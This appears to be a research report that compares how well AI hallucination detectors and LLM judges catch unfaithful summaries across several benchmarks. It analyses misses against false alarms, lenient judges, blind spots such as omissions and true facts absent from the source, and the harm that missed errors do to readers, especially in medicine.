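The share of errors exaggerates how far the detectors lean towards passing summaries, because the set contains mostly unfaithful ones. Of the 750 summaries, 424 have the label "unwanted", 77 "questionable", 74 "benign" and 175 "consistent". Unwanted hallucinations make up 57% of the set, so a detector that was equally likely to be wrong about every kind of summary would make 57% of its errors on them.

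For misses to make up more than 70% of the detector's errors, its miss rate must be at least 2.4 times its false-alarm rate, assuming it misses questionable and unwanted hallucinations equally often. The detector is therefore more prone to misses than to false alarms. But the share of errors that are misses also depends on how many summaries in the test set are unfaithful. If only 10% were, a detector with the same ratio would make nearly four false alarms for every miss.

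Sensitivity is a better measure because it does not depend on the mix of summaries. GPT-4o and HHEM-2.1-Open caught 16% and 9% of unfaithful summaries, which confirms that they tend to pass bad ones. The DeBERTa version of MiniCheck was about twice as likely to flag a faithful summary as to miss an unfaithful one, even though unwanted hallucinations made up 42% of its errors.

An additional analysis by Bao and colleagues casts some doubt on the top score. They compared RAGAS's verdicts on individual statements with human labels for each sentence, and balanced accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. At least some of the drop occurred because sentences that RAGAS had not checked counted as consistent. Still, a detector can correctly flag a summary because of the wrong sentence, and this is counted as correct when whole summaries are scored.

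#### Two sets of scores for the same summaries

Tamber and colleagues report different scores on FaithBench, partly because they defined the classes differently.

| | Bao and colleagues | Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label for each summary | Worst label from any annotator | Most severe label that a majority of annotators gave |
| Questionable summaries | Count as unfaithful | Excluded |
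| Benign summaries | Count as faithful | Excluded |
| Unfaithful summaries | 501 | 396 |
| Faithful summaries | 249 | 203 |

Excluding the 151 questionable and benign summaries had little effect on trained detectors, even though people find those cases the hardest to classify. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.0% in one paper and 52.6% in the other, TrueTeacher 52.9% and 53.3%, and the larger AlignScore 52.0% and 50.3%. GPT-4o with a prompt based on FACTS Grounding rose from 52.2% to 65.9%. The two teams used different versions of that prompt, so the wording probably explains more of GPT-4o's gain than the change of labels does.

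Even on the clearer cases, the detectors missed most hallucinations. At its best, o3-mini had a sensitivity of about 44% and a specificity of about 94%, calculated from the two scores that Tamber and colleagues report. GPT-4o with the reasoning prompt caught about 29% of hallucinations, and MiniCheck 7B caught about 30%.

The largest change came from splitting summaries into claims. HHEM-2.1-Open caught about 8% of unfaithful summaries when it judged each summary as a whole, and about 60% when it judged claims separately. Its specificity fell from about 97% to 73%. This comparison favours claim splitting because HHEM's verdicts on whole summaries, but not on claims, helped to select the test set. On TofuEval, splitting lowered HHEM's balanced accuracy from 69.4% to 60.9%.

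### Sentences from newer summarisers

Ding and colleagues published the VeriGray test set in October 2025. Its 412 summaries include new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, as well as some from FaithBench. Detectors judge one sentence at a time. The scores exclude sentences that need outside knowledge, have two meanings or state no facts, which leaves about 300 unfaithful and 1,500 faithful sentences.

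Ding and colleagues report balanced accuracy and sensitivity. Specificity follows from the definition of balanced accuracy:

specificity = 2 × balanced accuracy − sensitivity

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | ≈ 94.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | ≈ 93.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.5% | 39.0% | ≈ 98.0% | 80.1% |
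| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 38.7% | ≈ 93.5% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | ≈ 95.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | ≈ 99.5% | 90.1% |
| ReDeEP | 57.1% | 66.7% | ≈ 47.5% | 20.1% |

GPT-5 missed 29% of unfaithful sentences and DeepSeek-V3 missed 79%. DeepSeek-V3 flagged only about 70 of the 1,800 sentences, but was nearly always right when it did. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons at length before answering, caught three times as many unfaithful sentences as DeepSeek-V3 but raised more false alarms.

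MiniCheck 7B and ReDeEP have similar balanced accuracies but opposite weaknesses. ReDeEP uses a language model's internal states to estimate whether text came from the source or from the model's own memory. It caught about 200 of the 300 unfaithful sentences but wrongly flagged about 795 faithful ones, while MiniCheck caught 77 and wrongly flagged 62. ReDeEP therefore raised about six more false alarms for each additional unfaithful sentence it caught. Both results depend on the threshold. Ding and colleagues ran ReDeEP with settings from its original paper, using Llama 2 to process summaries written by other models. A threshold tuned for VeriGray might have given a different balance between detections and false alarms.

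GPT-5's lead may be slightly too large. Annotators rechecked labels after disagreements from five models, including GPT-5 but not MiniCheck or the DeepSeek models, so labels that wrongly counted against GPT-5 were more likely to be corrected. Giving GPT-5 retrieved web pages raised its balanced accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.6%, even though the search covered just the pages that annotators had collected as evidence. The small gain is unsurprising because the score excludes the sentences for which outside knowledge matters most.

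VeriGray is also unrepresentative of everyday text. Its source documents come from FaithBench, so detectors had disagreed about earlier summaries of most of them. The new summaries were not selected for such disagreement, which may be one reason GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did much better here than earlier models did on FaithBench.

Detectors' scores on sentences also differ from their scores on whole summaries. Suppose GPT-5 checked five-sentence summaries one sentence at a time and rejected a summary if it flagged any sentence. Assuming independent errors, it would reject about 27% of faithful summaries and about 77% of summaries with one unfaithful sentence, sometimes because of a false alarm on another sentence.

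In a check that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, an annotator who could not see the models' verdicts labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries in four test sets. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the models, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the set, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. These rates combine misses and false alarms, so models with similar rates may differ widely in sensitivity. On VeriGray, for example, GPT-5 was wrong about roughly 10% of sentences and DeepSeek-V3 about 13%, although their sensitivities differ by about 50 points.

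### Newer detectors on older summaries

Several 2026 papers test recent models on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that predate ChatGPT. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared trained detectors with general language models. They also tested HDM-4B-RL, a four-billion-parameter detector that they trained on about 18,000 synthetic examples. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a corrected text.

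Their version of SummEval has 294 unfaithful summaries and 1,306 faithful ones. They report raw accuracy and balanced accuracy, which they call recall. These two figures and the class sizes determine both error rates. For example, o4-mini classified 1,414 of the 1,600 summaries correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, so its sensitivity was 53% and its specificity was 96%.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
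|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 78.6% | 78.5% | ≈ 65% | ≈ 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.2% | 78.4% | ≈ 65% | ≈ 92% |
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 74.7% | ≈ 53% | ≈ 96% |
| HDM-4B-RL | 75.9% | 78.0% | ≈ 68% | ≈ 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.4% | 71.9% | ≈ 47% | ≈ 97% |
| Lynx 8B | 68.4% | 71.7% | ≈ 62% | ≈ 82% |
| AlignScore (larger version) | 65.6% | 62.4% | ≈ 26% | ≈ 99% |

Liu and colleagues rank detectors by macro-F1, and the top three are less than a point apart. Yet o4-mini missed 47% of unfaithful summaries and MiniCheck missed 35%. HDM-4B-RL had the highest sensitivity but came fourth because it raised more false alarms. They report identical values for HHEM and another detector, FactCG, on all four measures for SummEval, so one row may be a copying error.

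The Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. Reasoning raised sensitivity from about 41% to 65% for Qwen3-32B and from about 28% to 54% for Qwen3-4B. Specificity fell by about five points for the larger model and four for the smaller. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, differed from DeepSeek-V3 in the same direction on VeriGray.

MiniCheck 7B caught about 65% of the unfaithful summaries in SummEval, but only 26% of the unfaithful sentences in VeriGray and about 30% of the unfaithful summaries in FaithBench. The older summarisers in SummEval probably make more obvious errors, and its sources were not selected for disagreement among detectors. SummEval's strict labelling rule probably makes the sensitivities measured on it somewhat too low.

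Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and on the smaller QAGS-C, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. They report only raw accuracy. On SummEval this was 88.7% for GPT-5 Mini and 86.9% for Gemini, when passing every summary would score 81.6%. Their breakdown of the disputed cases shows how the errors divide. On QAGS-C, which has 122 unfaithful and 113 faithful summaries, the breakdown covers every dispute:

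| Model on QAGS-C | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 22 | 11 | ≈ 82% | ≈ 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 16 | ≈ 89% | ≈ 86% |

For SummEval, the breakdown covers only the first 100 of 242 disputes. If the other 142 were similar, GPT-5 Mini had a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 93%, and Gemini had about 75% and 89%. On these estimates, both models caught a larger share of hallucinations than any detector in the table from Liu and colleagues, even with little or no reasoning. But the prompts differed, and Atasoy and colleagues asked their models to look for an exact span of hallucinated text, which may have made them more likely to report one.

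These figures use the original labels. The models score higher against the revised labels, with Gemini reaching about 96% on QAGS-C, but the review process may have favoured the models.

### The newest models

Tests of models released since late 2025 do not show steady progress, and in one case a newer model flagged nothing. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization*, published in April 2026, describes a small model that summarises text in languages with little training data.

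In the 2026 paper, two LLM judges rated 1,000 of its summaries. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%.

Five annotators then checked 200 summaries without knowing which judge had given which verdict. Where the judges disagreed, the annotators sided with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the annotators must sometimes have accepted both verdicts. Even so, GPT-5.2 clearly passed many unfaithful summaries. It might have flagged some of them if the prompt had covered only hallucinations, but both judges also had to rate coverage, coherence and conciseness.

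*JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) tests JEV, a decision model. Decision models choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing any text. The test used 200 documents, each with its original summary and a version containing generated hallucinations. JEV scored 69.8%, GPT-5.4 69.3% and the older GPT-4.1 mini 69.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. The confidence intervals extend about four points either way, so the differences between the three could be due to chance. No person judged the summaries for the test, so an original summary with an unsupported detail would still count as faithful. Such errors would lower the highest score an accurate detector could get, by an unknown amount.

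The most recent results come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, published in October 2026. It compares five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. Annotators had marked at least one hallucination in 943 of them. The main scores combine results for summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data.

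| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| JEV | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | ≈ 2% | ≈ 70% |

GPT-6 Sol missed about 56 of the 943 hallucinated responses, while Perplexity Decider missed 297. But GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged about 499 of the 1,732 faithful responses, compared with 55 for Perplexity Decider. If 5% of a company's summaries were unfaithful and these rates applied, GPT-6 Sol would flag 32% of all summaries, and about one flag in seven would be correct. Perplexity Decider would flag 6%, and about half of its flags would be correct. Unfaithful summaries would make up 0.4% of those that GPT-6 Sol passed and 1.7% of those that Perplexity Decider passed.

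GPT-6 Sol's measured false-alarm rate probably overstates the true rate, because RAGTruth's annotators missed some hallucinations. Changing its confidence threshold might not reduce the real mistakes much, because 69% of its errors across all five types of hallucination in the study came with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

GPT-6 Sol's 82.7% isn't directly comparable with the 85.1% that GPT-4o reached in 2025. GPT-4o's score covers only RAGTruth's summaries and comes from a prompt that asked for reasoning, while GPT-6 Sol's combines three tasks and comes from verdicts given without an explanation. On the structured-data responses alone, GPT-6 Sol scored 79% and Perplexity Decider 86%, so GPT-6 Sol probably scored above 82.7% on the other two tasks. The responses come from models of 2023 and earlier, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so GPT-6 Sol's low miss rate may not carry over to the subtler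 mistakes in summaries by current models.

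## Which unfaithful content detectors miss, and why

Detectors catch some kinds of hallucination much more reliably than others. Language models rarely miss a summary that places Belfast in America, but they often miss a changed figure in a long summary or a true fact that the source does not contain. The relevant passage may be missing from the detector's input, or the detector may rely on outside knowledge, or it may identify an error but still rate the summary as faithful.

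### One altered detail in a long summary

In June 2026, Faujdar and Kadvani tested small detectors on HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated texts. Its hallucinated summaries are mostly faithful but contain subtle factual changes. An entailment model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.795 on answers to questions but only 0.567 on summaries.

Truncation caused much of the problem. The program passed the model only 800 characters of each source, and the median source had 3,458, so about three quarters of a typical document was left out. If the sentence that gives a date is missing, the correct date and an altered one both look unsupported. Truncation therefore causes false alarms as well as misses. The published scores imply that the model flagged 71% of the unfaithful summaries but also about 60% of the faithful ones.

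Faujdar and Kadvani then gave the same model different amounts of the source:

| Source text given to the model | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| 400 characters | 0.507 |
| 800 characters | 0.567 |
| 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| All of it, in 800-character chunks | 0.683 |

The result at 3,200 characters is worse than at 1,600 because most inputs of that size exceed the 512 tokens the model was set up to handle. Chunking, which AlignScore also uses, avoids this limit but takes about twenty times as many runs of the model. Even with chunking, summaries remained much harder to check than answers to questions, so truncation explains only part of the failure.

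Detectors can also miss an unfaithful sentence when the rest of the summary is faithful. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that HHEM caught 67.2% of HaluEval's hallucinated answers but only 32.2% of its hallucinated summaries. They attributed this gap to HHEM giving the whole summary one score, which the faithful sentences keep high. They divided each summary into segments, retrieved the matching parts of the source, and flagged the summary if any segment scored low. This raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 54.4% but lowered specificity from 79.4% to 69.0%.

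The same change lowered sensitivity from 67.2% to 54.1% on answers to questions, which are short. Checking segments therefore seems to help mainly when there is enough faithful text to hide an error. The new method also changed which parts of the source HHEM received, so segmentation may not account for the whole gain. A different team, Zhang and colleagues, found in August 2026 that annotators also tend to pass summaries with a single bad sentence, so test sets labelled by people may conceal some such misses.

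A stronger model cannot make up for missing source text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave 1,100 claims to three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8), with and without the source documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it, so even the weakest judge with the source beat the best one without it by almost 19 points.

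The judge needs only the relevant part of the source. In a test on answers based on retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source.

Current models can read much longer documents than the small detectors, so truncation is now largely avoidable, but finding one altered detail is still difficult. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. They suggest that the judge could not make use of a source that long.

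### True statements that the source does not contain

A language model may accept a statement because it learned in training that the statement is true. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this with 1,336 news summaries. They left 425 faithful summaries unchanged, added a correct description of a person, place or organisation to 501 others, and added an incorrect one to the remaining 410. For example, they might add "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America" to a summary that mentions Belfast.

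The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the source and whether it was true. The table gives the share of summaries for which GPT-4o got both right.

| Summary | Direct verdict | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 50.6% | 73.4% |
| With a true addition | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| With a false addition | 94.9% | 94.4% |

These figures don't measure sensitivity, because GPT-4o's answer counted as wrong if it called a true addition false, even though it had flagged the summary. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the errors GPT-4o made when it reasoned before answering. In 19, it had passed the summary because it either relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added fact came from the source. If those cases are typical, GPT-4o passed about half of the summaries with a true addition.

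Larger models were not better at classifying true additions. Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly classified 40.9% of them, compared with 19.0% for the 32-billion model and 18.4% for the 72-billion model. The two larger models were better at classifying false additions. One plausible reason is that larger models encode more facts from training, so more of the true additions match those facts.

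The test may exaggerate the problem for an ordinary detector. Asking about truth and faithfulness in the same prompt could lead a judge to confuse them, and all the additions have the same form, a short description after a name. But some popular tests do not reveal this weakness. FaithBench, for example, counts a judge as correct when it passes a harmless true addition.

The judges in this experiment date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. Some newer evidence suggests that world knowledge still affects judges. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models generated from true, fictional and counterfactual data. People and an LLM judge scored the same texts, and the gap between their scores depended on whether the data were true.

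Judges also differed from one another. On a five-point faithfulness scale, DeepSeek scored texts based on counterfactual data 0.18 points lower than those based on true data, while Kimi scored them 0.05 points lower. These are averages for text generated from structured data, so they do not measure how many hallucinations a judge would miss in summaries.

### Lenient judges

Some judges flag almost no unfaithful content even when they are given the whole source. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization*, GPT-5.2 passed all 1,000 Bengali summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about a quarter of them. Human annotators mostly agreed with Claude where the two judges disagreed.

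The judges had disagreed on half of the summaries that the annotators checked. On the other half, the annotators agreed with both judges in 93% of cases. On whether a summary contained a hallucination, Claude matched the annotators 82% of the time and GPT-5.2 41%. GPT-5.2 had passed every summary, so the annotators must have found hallucinations in about 59% of the summaries behind its 41% figure. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they reviewed the summaries blind.

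GPT-5.2 gave an average score of 9.64 out of 10 for faithfulness, compared with Claude's 7.82, but the two models gave almost the same scores for coverage of the source, at 6.46 and 6.26.

Judges can also be lenient when a summary states a claim with more certainty than its source. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies AI systems that store notes from conversations. In one example, a user writes "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system records that Alice was elevated to administrator status. Kwon does not call this a hallucination, because the claim itself is preserved. It is one under the definition of faithfulness used here, since a rumour of a promotion does not establish that the promotion happened.

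Kwon tested two judges on 44 real notes, 20 of which had faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six of the 20 with no false alarms, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten with one false alarm. A program that mainly looked for dropped words such as "reportedly" or "if" caught 19 but raised seven false alarms. Haiku did much better on a separate set that Kwon wrote to get past the word lists, catching 24 of 26 faulty notes. Its low score on the real notes was therefore not due to a general inability to recognise such changes.

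Leniency depends on the judge and how it is used. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on news summaries, where it found 84% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 31% of the correct ones. They ran it three times and counted an error if any run reported it, which makes a judge stricter. GPT-6 Sol was also strict on RAGTruth, with few misses but many false alarms.

Stronger models have been less lenient in some cases, but not consistently. Sonnet 5 did better than Haiku on a small sample, but GPT-5.2, a recent and capable model at the time, passed all 1,000 Bengali summaries.

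### Reasoning that ends in a pass

Sometimes a judge identifies an unsupported phrase but still rates the summary faithful. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the source describes a study of family health in Scotland, and the summary adds that Scotland is a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o flagged the summary when it gave a direct verdict. When it reasoned first, it identified the added phrase, called it factual but irrelevant to the core details, and concluded that the summary was faithful.

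This happened often enough to affect the totals. With reasoning, GPT-4o classified 21.8% of true additions correctly, down from 40.5% without it, but classified far more of the faithful summaries correctly. The share of true additions classified correctly also fell for all four Qwen2.5 judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, though for two of them by only one to three percentage points.

*Faithful or Fabricated?*, published in May 2026, examines a related problem called rationalisation bias, in which a judge gives a plausible explanation that does not reflect what determined its verdict. The researchers gave five small judges pairs of summaries with equivalent content, labelling one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program. When the researchers swapped the labels, the judges' explanations changed considerably, even when the verdict stayed the same.

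In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. The table shows how far, in percentage points, these changes moved the five judges' verdicts towards the altered summary.

| How the judge reached its verdict | Padding | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Reasoning about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
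| Quoting evidence before scoring | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Reasoning about set criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding and tone, but it also helped them recognise ties. Without labels or altered wording, judges that reasoned this way recognised 71% to 84% of equivalent pairs as ties, while those giving direct verdicts recognised almost none. The results suggest that a confidently worded hallucination could be more likely to go undetected, but the experiment did not test this because the judges were choosing the better of two summaries rather than looking for hallucinations.

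A judge's internal states may also contain information about an error that does not affect its score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate SummEval summaries for consistency with the source. They recorded each model's internal states just before it gave a rating, and trained a simple classifier to predict expert ratings from those states.

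For Qwen 3.5, the classifier agreed with the experts more closely than the model's own ratings did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.694 compared with 0.532). For Gemma 3, the model's own ratings agreed more closely (0.639 compared with 0.557). Some of Qwen 3.5's misses may therefore come from how it turns its assessment into a score. This evidence is indirect, because alpha is not a miss rate and the classifier had the advantage of learning from expert ratings. Haldar and colleagues also did not test whether the judges use the same information as the classifier when they choose a score.

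Models trained to reason at length seem to do better than older models prompted to think step by step. Qwen3-32B caught many more of SummEval's unfaithful summaries with reasoning switched on. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a similar advantage in finding faulty steps inserted into chains of reasoning. All three judges caught the same 79.8% of the faults. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, missed 40 faults that the other two judges caught, while the reasoning model o4-mini missed four that the other two caught. Neither test measures true additions separately, and these are the errors that GPT-4o tended to explain away.

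### Unfamiliar domains, languages and summarisers

A detector may rely on patterns that do not hold for other kinds of text. Kumar and colleagues built a detector from an entailment model that links each claim to evidence in the source. On text that stayed close to its source, it found 92.7% of marked errors, slightly more than an LLM judge did, with a quarter fewer false alarms. Its balanced accuracy on summaries, which paraphrase more, was 52.2%, barely above chance.

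Testing a detector on the examples used to build it can be misleading. Kwon wrote a set of phrases expressing doubt or attributing a claim to someone, then added forty terms to existing word lists to catch them, which raised the share caught from 25% to 92%. The lists caught only 14% of a second set of similar phrases that had not been used to choose the terms. Three more rounds of additions, drawn from other collections of text, raised this to 29% (four of 14 phrases). A trained detector is more flexible than a word list, but it can also score well by learning the errors typical of its training data.

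Specialised subjects add errors that only an expert would notice. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests language models on Korean court documents. In one case, the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and declared a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary stating that the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning and that capacity depended on something like a fixed IQ score. GPT-4o accepted a summary that went beyond the judgment and argued for a different outcome. Both examples come from one case, and they do not show whether the language or the law caused the difficulty.

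Kumar and colleagues found a more measurable effect in translations from English into two other languages, where giving the judge the English source reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 points. They suggest that the source led the judge to focus on comparing meanings in a language it reads less well. Language alone does not determine the outcome, since Claude and GPT-5.2 judged the same Bengali summaries very differently.

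Detectors can also become less accurate when the summarising model changes. TrueTeacher, which was trained on the mistakes of older systems, did much worse on the language-model summaries in RAGTruth, although other differences between the test sets may explain part of the drop.

General-purpose language models have reduced this problem, at least in English. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less than TrueTeacher's across older summaries, RAGTruth and meeting summaries. The Korean and Bengali cases suggest that this stability may not extend to other languages or specialised fields.

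### Omissions

A summary can mislead even if the source supports every word. In the earlier example, high winds stopped Tuesday's ferry and its passengers crossed on Wednesday. A summary might read, "The 140 passengers booked on Tuesday's ferry crossed to Calais." This is faithful, but most readers would assume the ferry sailed on Tuesday. A faithfulness detector should pass it, because it checks only the claims made and the problem is that the summary omits the delay.

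A detector can catch a missing qualifier when its absence makes a claim broader than the source supports. For example, a source may report that a treatment works in adults under 40, while the summary says only that it works. If the summary instead leaves out a separate sentence about serious side effects, there is no unsupported claim for the detector to catch.

*TriBench-Ko* includes a summary of the mortgage case that correctly reports the contract as void but omits the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary, even though a lawyer relying on it would not learn why the lower court was wrong.

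Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. Suppose it reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well. Their program changes this to two thirds, leaves the summary alone, and measures how probable a language model finds the summary with each version of the source:

change = average log probability with the original source − average log probability with the altered source

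If the summary gives the figure as three quarters, it should become less probable when the source changes. If the summary omits the figure, its probability should change little. A small change in probability therefore suggests an omission.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one summary that included a chosen fact and a version without it. With up to three alterations to the source per fact, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.764 and 0.825 for four language models. The best method that did not alter the source, an entailment model that checked whether the summary implied the fact, reached 0.640.

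Much of the signal came from wording. With one alteration per fact, the area under the curve was between 0.713 and 0.779, but it fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning. Someone must also specify the fact to look for, so the method cannot identify which omissions matter.

Stronger models do not remove this limitation, because even a perfect faithfulness detector would pass a faithful summary that leaves out something important. A judge needs a separate instruction to assess coverage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one in the Bengali test, and both gave coverage the lowest average score of the four qualities they rated.

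## When a missed hallucination costs more than a false alarm

A missed hallucination can lead someone to act on a statement that the source does not support, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or keeps a good summary from its readers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) write in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, which tests detectors on answers to questions, that misses may lead users to trust unreliable output and false alarms may suppress correct answers. Which error does more harm depends largely on what people do with a summary after the detector flags or passes it.

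### Why a miss may be worse

Suppose a hospital's software summarises patients' records, a detector checks each summary, and a doctor compares every flagged summary with the record. If the detector flags a faithful summary, the doctor loses only a few minutes on the comparison and can still use the summary. If it misses an unfaithful one, nobody makes the comparison, and the harm depends on what the error is and what someone does because of it.

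A pass can also make readers less careful. Suppose that without a detector, readers check summaries against their sources well enough to find 40% of the unfaithful ones. They then adopt detector A from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 30%, and stop checking the summaries it passes. The number of unfaithful summaries missed rises from 60 to 70 in every 100. A pass from detector A does not justify the extra trust, because when 10% of summaries are unfaithful, it lowers the chance that a summary is unfaithful only to 8%.

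Misses are also harder to count than false alarms. A doctor who checks a flagged summary finds out whether the flag was right, but the hospital can count misses only if someone also checks summaries that passed. Staff will complain about false alarms but not about errors they never noticed, so a manager who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will make the detector more lenient.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, measured false alarms and misses separately when they tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. They define a hallucination in a review as a claim about the paper that the paper contradicts or does not support. Annotators inspected 200 of one detector's flags and confirmed 11 as hallucinations. Because inspecting flags cannot reveal misses, two experts also compared 1,161 reviews with the papers, without using any detector's output, and found 20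 hallucinations.

These arguments assume that a person checks each flag against the source. Some software blocks flagged text automatically, as AWS's check does on one of its settings. Nobody then notices or corrects a false alarm, so false alarms are as hard to learn from as misses.

### How a wrong summary affects its readers

One experiment suggests that readers often would not notice an error that the detector missed, even if they had seen the events themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (September 2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an accurate or misleading summary of it. The experiment did not test detectors, and participants did not see a verdict on whether their summary was faithful.

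SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a 25-second animation with either a stop sign or a yield sign at the junction. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a test of 12 two-choice questions. After the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, 328 participants remained.

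Of the people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give about 50%. The misleading summary therefore led to about 39 fewer correct answers per 100 readers. Participants had not forgotten the whole video, since 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or at night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the effect was the same whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or to a person. Participants who distrusted AI were no less affected.

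The effect may be smaller in everyday use, because participants took the test straight after reading the summary. In a 1978 experiment with the same two signs, which SmarterArticles also describes, misleading information had a larger effect when it was given just before the test than just after the event. Participants also had to rely on memory. A doctor or editor can usually reopen the source, but has little reason to do so if the detector has passed the summary.

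Sim and colleagues themselves put the wrong signs into the summaries, so the result does not measure the effect of errors that AI systems make unprompted. They examined those errors separately, in 20 summaries that ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced from the videos. According to SmarterArticles, 60% of these summaries added something that was not in the video, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. A faithfulness detector is not designed to catch that omission.

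People can also underestimate how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them as less influential than the reviews. But the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said it was.

General warnings about AI-generated information may not help much. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 participants, using a misleading article written by an AI. Teaching people to distrust AI-generated information lowered their general trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either, but debunking the misinformation itself was effective.

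If the same holds for summaries, detecting a hallucination does little good when the software only displays "may contain errors" beside the text. The error could still do almost as much harm as one the detector missed, so someone has to correct the statement or withhold it.

These experiments tested misleading text, labels and warnings. No participant saw a detector's verdict on a summary, so the results don't show how much more people trust a summary that passes or how many flags they follow up.

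### Medical summaries

Some of the clearest reasons to put sensitivity first come from medicine. In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for discharge summaries, which guide patients' medication and follow-up care after they leave hospital, so errors in them carry over into later treatment. One example changes an aspirin dose from 81 mg to 325 mg. Ye and colleagues warn that a single dosage error can be fatal, that missing a cancer diagnosis may delay treatment, and that invented laboratory results may lead to unnecessary procedures.

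CuraView compares each sentence of a summary with the patient's records and treats direct contradictions as the most critical errors. In a test on summaries for 50 patients, it detected contradictions with 90.9% sensitivity and 76.5% precision. For every 100 contradictions, it caught about 91 and raised about 28 false alarms. In a hospital, those false alarms would be worthwhile if each missed contradiction endangered a patient.

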